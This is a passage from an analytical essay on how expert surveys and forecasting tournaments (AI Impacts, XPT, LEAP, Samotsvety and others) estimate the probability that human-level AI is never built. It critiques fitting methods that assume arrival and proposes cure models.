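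Walsh also compared this kind of survey with Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows, in which 25% answered "never". He thought the results were similar if Etzioni's question is treated as asking about a 90% chance, for which 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never". He added that Etzioni's question was too ambiguous to support many conclusions. If Fellows chose "never" only when they thought it more likely than not, the comparable figure is the 4.1% who ticked "never" for a 50% chance, which is far below 25%.

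### "Never" at the 2009 AGI conference

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 participants in a 2009 AGI conference about four milestones: passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and reaching superhuman intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the researchers asked for a best-estimate date and for dates at confidence levels of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%.

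Some participants answered "never", but the counts come from two bloggers' readings of a chart. The chart accompanied a magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). A blog post with the same title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports that nine of the 21 participants answered "never" for superhuman intelligence and eleven expected it by the 2040s. Another post, *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010), also gives nine and adds that smaller but significant minorities doubted the more modest milestones.

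Nine of 21 is 43%, which is surprisingly high for a conference devoted to building general intelligence. As the second blogger put it, people who doubt that such machines are possible have little reason to attend. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel and colleagues' description of most of their experts as optimistic and only "a few" as more pessimistic about the timing. The choice of milestone may explain the difference. As in Etzioni's poll, the question was about superhuman intelligence, so the nine were not necessarily skeptical about human-level AI.

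The magazine article reports that every participant, including the most pessimistic, gave at least a 10% chance that some of the milestones would be reached within a few decades. So no participant can have put more than a 90% probability on all four milestones never being reached. But a third-grade exam is far easier than most human professions, and one participant remarked that a machine might pass it through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a child. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many participants thought HLMI impossible.

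### Asking for the probability directly

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly asked AI researchers for the probability that human-level AI will never be built. Two surveys from those years about conscious machines show that the question is easy to ask.

Dreksler and colleagues directly asked both AI researchers and members of the American public for the probability that AI systems with subjective experience will never exist. The median answer was 25% among the public and 10% among the researchers, and the averages were 37% and 29%. They also asked some respondents for the probability that such a system will exist by 2100, so we can estimate how much of the remaining probability is for a date after 2100 and how much is for never.

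| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability by 2100 | 61% | 58% |
| Residual after 2100 | 39% | 42% |
| Average probability of never | 29% | 37% |
| Left for arrival after 2100 | about 10% | about 5% |

On these averages, about three-quarters of the probability that researchers did not assign to arrival by 2100 went to "never", and the rest to arrival after 2100. The split is approximate because only respondents who received the fixed-year version gave a probability for 2100, while the "never" figures cover both versions. It also can't be assumed to hold for HLMI, since someone can doubt that machines will be conscious without doubting what they will be able to do.

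Dreksler and colleagues also gave some respondents a fixed-probability version with no "never" option, so even a researcher who put the probability of never at 30% had to name a year for a 90% chance. The researchers' median answer for that year was 2100. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable. Müller and Bostrom had included a "never" option a decade earlier, but they didn't ask directly for the probability of never, so their survey could only give a range for it.

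In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts from fields including digital minds research, AI, philosophy and forecasting for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They asked separately whether digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible in principle and when someone will create one. The median expert gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible, 20% that they would exist by 2030 and 65% that they would exist by 2100.

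The gap between 90% and 65% suggests that these experts' doubts about digital minds arriving this century came only partly from thinking such minds impossible. Medians don't subtract exactly, but about 10 of the 35 points of doubt reflect that view. The other 25 or so cover futures in which digital minds are possible but arrive after 2100 or are never created. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample may overrepresent experts who think digital minds particularly likely or important, so the 90% may be high.

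A questionnaire on human-level AI would need separate questions about whether it is possible in principle and whether it will be built, because the answers can differ even without a ban or a catastrophe. A machine could break no law of nature and still be too difficult for anyone to design. A researcher who believed that would give a high probability both to human-level AI being possible and to "never". Readers would need both answers to tell that the researcher expected the obstacle to be difficulty rather than impossibility.

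## Large researcher surveys whose statistics assume arrival

The most widely quoted forecasts of human-level AI come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who have published AI papers four times since 2016. News reports usually give the year by which these researchers think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 50% likely. To calculate that year, the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers that must eventually reach 100%, so the forecast assigns zero probability to HLMI never being built, regardless of what respondents believed.

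Assuming that human-level AI will arrive hardly affects a forecast about 2040, but it greatly affects forecasts for the centuries after 2100. The raw answers contain some information about "never" that the published curves leave out.

### Four waves of the same survey

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
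| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first two waves went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues report that 15% of the 18,459 people with working email addresses replied that year. They offered everyone a $50 reward because a pilot had shown that it raised the response rate.

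Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The analysts think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers are more confident than their colleagues that HLMI will arrive, the survey somewhat overstates the field's doubts.

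Each respondent saw only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

### How three answers become a forecast

Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI or FAOL would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The 40-year horizon was originally a mistake, but AI Impacts kept it so that the survey waves would stay comparable.

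In both formats, each person supplies three points on a graph of probability against time. Grace and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. They fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three points. The best fit is the one with the smallest squared errors in probability.
2. For every future year, they average the heights of all the fitted curves, giving the two formats equal weight.
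3. They read off the year in which the average crosses 50%.

The gamma curve has the formula

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

where k controls the curve's shape and θ stretches it in time. The factor in front of the integral makes the total probability equal 1. F(t) therefore approaches 100% for every possible k and θ, and so does any average of such curves.

Suppose three researchers' fitted curves give HLMI a 95%, 80% and 5% chance of arriving by 2100, an average of 60%. If the third researcher thinks HLMI is impossible and the other two are sure it will come eventually, the true average should level off at about 67%. The fitted average will instead keep climbing toward 100%, because the third researcher's curve must eventually rise toward 100% too.

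Grace and colleagues also made a forecast from the pace of past progress. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then projected the same rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This method also assumes arrival, because steady progress at a constant rate will eventually cover any fixed distance.

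### What happened to people who typed "never"

Respondents could say that HLMI would never arrive only by typing it into the text field for a number of years in the fixed-probability questions. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues replaced those entries with 100,000,000 years. They left other very late answers unchanged, except that they read any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year. Someone who meant 2,500 years would therefore have been recorded in the analysis as answering 477 years.

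They report that their results were insensitive to the choice of 100,000,000 years to represent "never". The way the curves are fitted explains why. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give 20 years for a 10% chance, 60 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance. A gamma curve that passes through the first two points reaches 90% after about 135 years and 99% after about 230. At 100,000,000 years it is at 100%, only 10 percentage points above the third point. Any gamma curve that stayed at 90% for that long would miss the first two points by much more, so the fitted curve is one that misses the third. The fit would be the same if "never" were entered as 10,000 years.

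This respondent believed that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%, but counts in the average as 99% sure that it will exist by about 2250.

People who typed "never" for all three probabilities had more influence. Their curves reach 50% only after 100 million years, so they stay close to zero over any timescale likely to matter. The procedure therefore roughly preserves the view that HLMI is impossible, but it erases the view that HLMI has, say, a 30% chance of never arriving.

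Very few people typed "never". Neither version of the paper gives a count in its main text, but the averages that Adamczewski published allow an estimate, if his data still record "never" as 100,000,000 years. Roughly 860 people gave years for HLMI. For a 90% chance, their median answer was 50 years but the average was 457,000, which about four entries of 100,000,000 would produce. For a 50% chance, the average was 1,310 years. A single "never" would have pushed that above 100,000, so apparently nobody typed it there.

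| Chance asked about | Average answer, HLMI | Estimated "never" entries, HLMI | Average answer, FAOL | Estimated "never" entries, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 years | 0 | 508,000 years | 2 |
| 50% | 1,310 years | 0 | 784,000 years | 3 |
| 90% | 457,000 years | 4 | 1,010,000 years | 4 |

These counts are probably close to the maximum, since a few people may have typed enormous numbers themselves. About 390 people answered about FAOL, so around 1% of them typed "never" for a 90% chance, compared with about 0.5% for HLMI.

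In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing. That is more than thirty times the share in the AI Impacts survey, even though Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI much more loosely, which should have made "never" less common. AI progress between 2013 and 2023 may explain part of the drop, as may differences in who was surveyed. But the main cause is most likely that Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box and AI Impacts did not. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that HLMI will never be built will probably enter a large number if the form asks only for a number of years.

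Nearly everyone who answered in the fixed-probability format named a year by which they saw a 90% chance of arrival. Taken at face value, those answers would limit the average probability of never to about 10% for HLMI and 11% for FAOL. The limit is much weaker for respondents who gave probabilities. On average, they put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 54.6%, which leaves up to 45% for never. For FAOL within 50 years, the average was 24.7%, which leaves up to 75%.

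AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. Yet the median person asked for a date said HLMI would be 90% likely in 50 years, while the median person asked for a probability gave it 50% within 40 years. A ten-year difference seems too small to explain a 40-point gap. People seem to express more confidence when asked for a 90% date than when they state a probability themselves, so the 10% limit deserves some suspicion.

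### Two curves that agree for fifty years

The fixed-year format has a different problem. Its latest date is only 40 or 50 years away, so the answers give little information about the long run. An invented example illustrates this.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that full automation will never happen. If it does happen, the researcher expects it fairly soon, with an average wait of 25 years. The probability of arrival within t years is then

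F(t) = 0.30 × (1 − e^(−t/25))

A second researcher is certain that full automation will come but thinks it could take a very long time. This researcher's view follows a Weibull curve, another standard model of waiting times:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/311)^0.66)

| Years from now | 70% chance of never | No chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| 50 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 29.5% | 38% |
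| 500 | 30% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 88% |
| In the long run | 30% | 100% |

Across the three dates in the FAOL question, the two researchers differ only at 20 years, by 1.3 percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If both researchers round to the nearest 5%, both will write 10%, 15% and 25%, and no statistical method can tell them apart from those answers.

An analyst who fits only curves that reach 100% will attribute the second view to both of them. The curve would fit the three answers very well, but those answers are equally consistent with a 70% chance that human-level AI will never be built.

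An answer about the next 50 years limits how much probability a respondent can put on never. Someone who gives a 60% chance of arrival within 50 years can't put more than 40% on never. But the limit excludes almost nothing for people who give low probabilities, who are the most likely to doubt arrival altogether. At least half of the people who gave probabilities for FAOL put its chance at 10% or less within 50 years, so each of them could put almost anything from zero to 90% or more on never.

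### A model with room for "never"

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has a standard way to handle events that may never happen. Cancer researchers need it because some patients relapse after treatment while others are cured. A model that assumes every patient will eventually relapse counts a cured patient as one who will relapse after a very long time.

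A cure model, also called a cure-fraction model, estimates the share of cases in which an event never happens and the timing of the event in the rest. For AI, these are q and G(t) in the earlier formula F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t). The first researcher's curve in the example is a cure model with q = 70%.

Replacing the gamma curve with a gamma cure model would be easy, but with the present questions it would often give an unreliable value of q. The model has three unknowns, k, θ and q, and each respondent gives only three answers. For many respondents the model could match all three answers exactly, leaving no data to test the fit. For the two researchers who wrote 10%, 15% and 25%, quite different values of q would fit about equally well.

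Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends too early. They trust an estimate of the share of patients cured only if they have followed patients long enough to see relapses almost stop. Surveys can instead ask researchers about dates centuries away. At 500 years, the two invented researchers would answer 30% and 74%, a gap large enough to tell them apart.

Asking each person for q would be simpler still. The analyst could then fit G(t) to the remaining probability, and the average curve would level off where the respondents' answers implied it should.

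A cure model would also make better use of answers like those of the respondent who typed "never" only for a 90% chance. It would keep the answers of 20 and 60 years and let the curve level off somewhere between 50% and 90%. The exact level would still be a guess, but any level in that range would be closer to the respondent's view than certain arrival.

The change would probably not move the headline date for HLMI much. In the 2023 wave, the 50% date was 24 years away, within the 40 years the respondents considered. The FAOL date could move more, since it was 93 years away and half of the respondents gave no answer about anything beyond 50 years. For them, the curve between 50 and 93 years comes from the gamma formula. If many of those respondents doubted that full automation would ever come, 2116 is too early as a summary of their views.

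### Tasks, occupations and the far tail

Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet in all four waves, the researchers' 50% date for FAOL was 56 to 104 years later than their 50% date for HLMI.

The gap is even larger further out. Using the original method, Adamczewski calculated when each average curve from the 2023 wave reaches 20%, 50% and 80%:

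| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. By 2110, machines have an 80% chance of being able to do every task and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation. That leaves a 20% probability of "later or never" with the first wording and 50% with the second. An estimate of the probability of "never" based on this remainder would depend heavily on which question the analyst used.

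The FAOL curve takes more than 700 years to climb from 50% to 80%. Disagreement between respondents explains much of this slow rise. Adamczewski found that by 2080 and 2100 the individual curves form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. By 2500 most are near 100%, but a substantial minority still hold the average down.

Some of that minority surely think full automation will never happen, but the 20% that remains in 2843 is not an estimate of that probability. At least 15% of the people who gave probabilities for FAOL answered 0% or close to it for all three dates, and three zeros are compatible with an arrival in 2150, in the year 5000 or never. The shape of the curve after 2100 depends on how the fitting procedure extends such answers, and the procedure has to extend them upward. It therefore treats some people's lasting doubts as predictions of a late arrival, so the 20% isn't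 a reliable maximum either.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap between HLMI and FAOL. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, so people answering about FAOL could take account of wars and collapse. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there is a 37.5% chance that it will have prevented full automation by 2110 (1 − 50/80). Some people do expect that much disruption, but 37.5% is a very high average for thousands of researchers.

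The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who reads the phrase "every task" without a specific job in mind. Grace and colleagues also think some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

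The survey can't show why the FAOL and HLMI answers differ. If the reason is that respondents pictured particular jobs when asked about FAOL, those answers may be more considered, and the HLMI answers understate how much doubt researchers would have on reflection. But if respondents were confused about adoption, the FAOL answers overstate that doubt.

### Criticisms of the method, and the defense

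Adamczewski's reanalysis is the most thorough published criticism. He points out that AI Impacts never justified its choice of the gamma distribution and that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. In more than 15% of cases the fit was extremely poor. One respondent had given a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

He traces the worst cases to the use of squared errors in probability, which count a step from 90% to nearly 100% as no more serious than a step from 50% to 60%. He prefers log loss, which penalizes false certainty much more heavily. This matters a lot for studying "never", because doubts about eventual arrival show up near the top of the curve, where squared errors give too little weight to differences.

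When he replaced the gamma distribution with Weibull curves, a generalized gamma and flexible curves that match all three points exactly, the average hardly changed. This is good evidence that the published dates don't depend on the choice of formula, but every one of those curves also reaches 100%, so the result is no evidence about whether human-level AI will never be built. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later waves, but better-fitting curves alone would not remove the assumption of arrival.

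Adamczewski also recommends, though with very low confidence, reporting the median curve instead of the mean. The median is the worse choice for estimating the probability of never. Suppose 60% of researchers are certain HLMI will come and 40% are certain it won't. The mean of their true views levels off at 60%. The median rises to 100%, because in the long run the middle answer comes from someone who expects arrival, and the views of the other 40% don't show up in the result. Using medians and combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, he finds an 80% chance of automation by 2103. The range he publishes around that figure is more informative, because it shows that a quarter of the individual curves are at 25% or lower in that year.

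Combining the two questions is meant to stop readers from choosing the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers citing the 2023 survey and found that six reported a date only for HLMI, one reported dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest reported neither. Readers of that literature therefore mostly see the HLMI question, on which researchers express less doubt about the long run.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a subject are often poor forecasters of it, that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and that the large effects of question wording are evidence against the accuracy of any single answer. They argue that researchers still know the technology better than almost anyone and that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not an assumption built into every curve.

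Grace and colleagues have a better answer to the complaint that only 15% of people responded. Surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of about 10%. They kept the invitations vague so that people would not join or refuse because of the topic, and they report that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. This is an advantage over Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which Dreyfus refused to answer. Skeptics may still have been less willing to finish, despite the similar rates across groups, but the reward must have brought in some people with no strong views.

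Another of the survey's results is a median estimate of at least a 5% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this result is robust because four differently worded questions produced similar answers. The forecasts of arrival are much less robust by that standard. Asking for a year instead of a probability cuts the forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI from 34 years to 17, and asking about occupations instead of tasks adds about 70 years.

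## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys know the technology but have no proven skill at forecasting. Tournaments and panels also recruit superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about the near future. The organizers usually ask for the probability of human-level AI by a stated year. When that year is 2100, subtracting the answer from 100% gives the residual, the probability that it arrives later or never, without any fitted curve. In two Forecasting Research Institute exercises, the median residual was between 13% and 25%, but the organizers did not ask how much of it forecasters assigned to "never".

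### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The institute's report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) swaps the two group sizes, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the medians. Participants worked in teams over four stages to revise their forecasts and the written reasons for them.

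Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because nobody can check them in time to pay the forecasters. Partly for this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks. The organizers therefore scored long-run questions partly on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also paid for persuasive written reasons. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results, describes both as possible early signs that a long-range forecast is reliable.

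Reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts, is one of the few ways to reward a forecast of "never", since no date will ever prove that forecast right. But it rewards agreement, so if most participants share a mistaken assumption about the centuries after 2100, those who best predict the resulting forecasts will score best.

The tournament's most relevant question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar gives these medians:

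| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Residual after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 15% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 13% |

Only about a third of the superforecasters and fewer than one in five experts answered, so these figures deserve less weight than if all 169 tournament participants had. The superforecasters' estimate was 25 percentage points below the experts' for 2050 but only about 10 points below for 2100. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AGI would come.

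Bostrom was born in 1973, so he might not live to affirm an AGI that arrived in the 2080s. A forecaster who took the question literally would have counted such an arrival toward the residual probability. Most superforecasters probably didn't, since their median forecast was 54 percentage points higher for 2100 than for 2050.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views over four months of discussion. On the Bostrom question, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers fell by 42%, while that of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled. With only five AI experts, one person's change of mind could have caused the increase.

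The teams' written reasons were mostly about timing. Those who expected AGI later argued that scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from using more computing power and data, might stop holding, and that researchers would then need new breakthroughs. Like other doubts about current methods, this argument implies "never" only if the breakthroughs never come. Hadshar's summary also includes an argument that directly implies "never", which is that people may be living in a simulation in which they cannot build AGI.

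### How far the definition changes the residual

Forecasters in the same tournament estimated when an "advanced AI" system would exist. The system had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game in at most 100 hours of play. Forecasters gave the years by which they thought such a system was 5%, 50% and 95% likely to exist. The superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120, and the medians for all experts were 2029, 2046 and 2097.

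Anyone who gives an event a 95% chance of happening by 2120 can give at most a 5% chance that it never will. On the Bostrom question, superforecasters left a much larger chance, 25%, that the event would not happen by 2100. Some of the difference is because the 2120 forecast was for an easier target. But asking when something will happen also encourages people to assume that it will, and the AI Impacts surveys suggest that people express more confidence when they name dates than when they give probabilities. The 5% limit is therefore probably too low for AGI.

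Participants were much more doubtful under other definitions. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they answered a follow-up survey that offered no rewards for accuracy. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. It also covered transformative AI, defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual high by more than 15%.

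| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | Left over, superforecasters | Left over, all experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 87% | 75% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 96% | 84% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 97% | 90% |

Superforecasters left either a 25% or a 97% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2100, depending on how it was defined. The 97% mostly reflects doubt that economic growth will ever reach 15%. Someone could expect machines to do every job and still think that shortages of energy, land or factories would keep growth below that rate.

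The growth answers can't all be right, since an event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The answers about AGI were inconsistent in a similar way. About 26% of superforecasters gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it "will arise within the next 50 years". For experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. An estimate of "never" based on any one of these questions would have the same problem.

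The forecasting company Good Judgment asked another group of superforecasters to assess the premises of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they gave an 80% chance that the systems in his timing premise, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation, would exist by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that these answers are technically compatible. The remaining 20% and 60%, respectively, cover both arrival after 2070 and the possibility that the systems are never built.

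Low estimates of the danger from AI shouldn't count as doubts that human-level AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, but only about a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If the groups had disagreed only about whether advanced AI would arrive, the skeptics would have had to consider its arrival more than 160 times less likely than the concerned group did. Much more plausibly, they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterward.

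### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

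In the panel's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in which year they would agree, assuming that they did. The institute reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80% and, under the same condition, a 50% chance by 2047.

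The superforecasters were therefore no longer more doubtful than the experts. Their predictions of AI's effect on society by 2040 had also risen more than the experts' had. Panelists made these predictions on Silver's scale in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Individually, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one level.

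The 80% depends on the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to match the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In a footnote to its post, the institute gives a different definition, under which a commercial system must beat the best human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This sets a higher standard of performance, but it doesn't require success in every occupation or limit the cost. A system that outdid the best lawyers and programmers but failed as a school principal might meet the footnote's definition but not the main one. The institute doesn't explain the difference in the post.

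It also gives only the median answer, 80%, without the spread of individual answers. The average could be anywhere from 40%, if nearly half the experts answered zero, to 90%, if half answered 100%, so the average residual could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Neither extreme is likely, but the average probability of "never" can be well above the median, as it was in Dreksler and colleagues' survey on conscious machines.

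### Asking what other panelists will say

Counting a panel's votes is easier than defining AGI, and asking panelists to predict those votes lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. But the results are easy to misreport. In its first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. It reported the average predicted vote shares, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, as if they were the probabilities of those scenarios.

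Critics objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should one who is 99% sure. The institute accepted the point and, by early December, had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

This criticism doesn't apply in the same way to the AGI question in the eighth wave. The 80% answer to that question is a probability, because it refers to a definite event, a majority of panelists agreeing about AGI. But AGI could exist without that agreement.

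None of the first-wave scenarios described progress stopping. Even in the slow one, AI handled about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots made coffee in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 would have had to choose "slow", along with people who expected steady improvement, so the 28% is not an estimate of the chance of a plateau.

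### What the remaining 20% contains

The median expert's 80% leaves 20% for futures in which most panelists do not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Those futures fall into four groups, and the institute did not ask panelists to divide the 20% among them. Two invented forecasters show how differently they could do it:

| What happens | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives after 2100 | 13% | 2% |
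| AGI arrives by 2100, but most panelists do not agree that it has | 2% | 2% |
| A ban, a collapse or loss of interest prevents AGI permanently | 4% | 4% |
| Nobody ever solves the technical problem | 1% | 12% |
| Total | 20% | 20% |

Forecaster A's probability of never is 5%, and forecaster B's is 16%. They would have given the panel identical answers.

Human-level AI could arrive without experts agreeing that it has, because the definition requires success in every non-physical occupation. Panelists could argue for years about a system that does nearly all of them, or about whether it costs four or six times as much as a person. The system must also be commercially available, so one that a government kept secret would not count. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI already exists, which shows how much experts can disagree about the same systems.

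Panelists might also make the opposite error and agree that AGI exists when the best system still fails in some occupations. If no later system ever met the full definition, that outcome would still count toward the 80%. The 20% is therefore an upper bound on the probability of "never" only if the panel doesn't declare success too early.

Social causes, like technical failure, belong under "never" only if they are permanent. A ban that lasts until 2150 or a war from which civilization recovers would only delay AGI. The eighth wave asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but something that blocks it until then may have little effect on the following centuries. In the same wave, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts, which suggests that political resistance could come from the public.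 Opposition on that scale might slow AI down, but stopping it permanently would require a ban that held indefinitely in every capable country.

### Two hundred years of arithmetic

Multiplying the panel's 80% by each of the conditional quartiles gives a rough curve, with a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute did not publish this curve, and it is only an approximation, because the product of two medians need not equal the median answer to a combined question. Carlsmith found such a difference when he multiplied the superforecasters' medians for his premises and compared the result with their overall estimate. The curve also treats the panel's agreement as the arrival of AGI.

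On this curve, the probability that AGI has not arrived falls from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100, so it halves in 35 years. If it kept halving at that pace, it would be 10% in 2135 and 5% in 2170, and the probability of never would be zero. But it could also stop falling in 2100, or level off somewhere in between:

| Year | Never: 0% | Never: 10% | Never: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2065 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
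| 2100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2135 | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 2170 | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| 2300 | 0.4% | 10% | 20% |

In the middle column, 10% of the probability stays on "never" and the rest shrinks by two-thirds every 35 years. All three columns match the panel's answers exactly, so the answers are consistent with any probability of "never" from 0% to 20%.

The forecasts for earlier years are not a reliable guide to how much probability panelists gave to AGI never being built. The middle column fits a 10% probability of never, with the remaining 90% following a steady chance of about 3.2% a year from 2039 onward. Together these give 41% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. With no chance of never, the yearly chance has to fall from about 2.7% before 2065 to 2% afterward to match the same figures. But there is no reason to expect a steady yearly chance. Researchers might try the easiest routes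 to AGI first, which would make the yearly chance fall even if success were certain in the end. Disagreement among panelists could produce the same slowdown, because those who expect AGI soon would put most of their probability in the early years.

The 2022 tournament leaves the same ambiguity. The superforecasters' probability that human-level AI would still not exist fell from 79.5% for 2050 to 25.2% for 2100, halving about every 30 years. At that rate, it would fall to 8% by 2150, but their answers don't show whether they expected the decline to continue.

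### Eight forecasters and a ceiling

Two members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, stated what they expected in the long run (Samotsvety, 2023). In January 2023, eight members gave probabilities and dates for AGI, which they defined as a system that could pass for human in a test against a well-informed person with access to experts. On average, they put its chance at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average dates were 2026 for a 10% chance, 2041 for 50% and 2164 for 90%.

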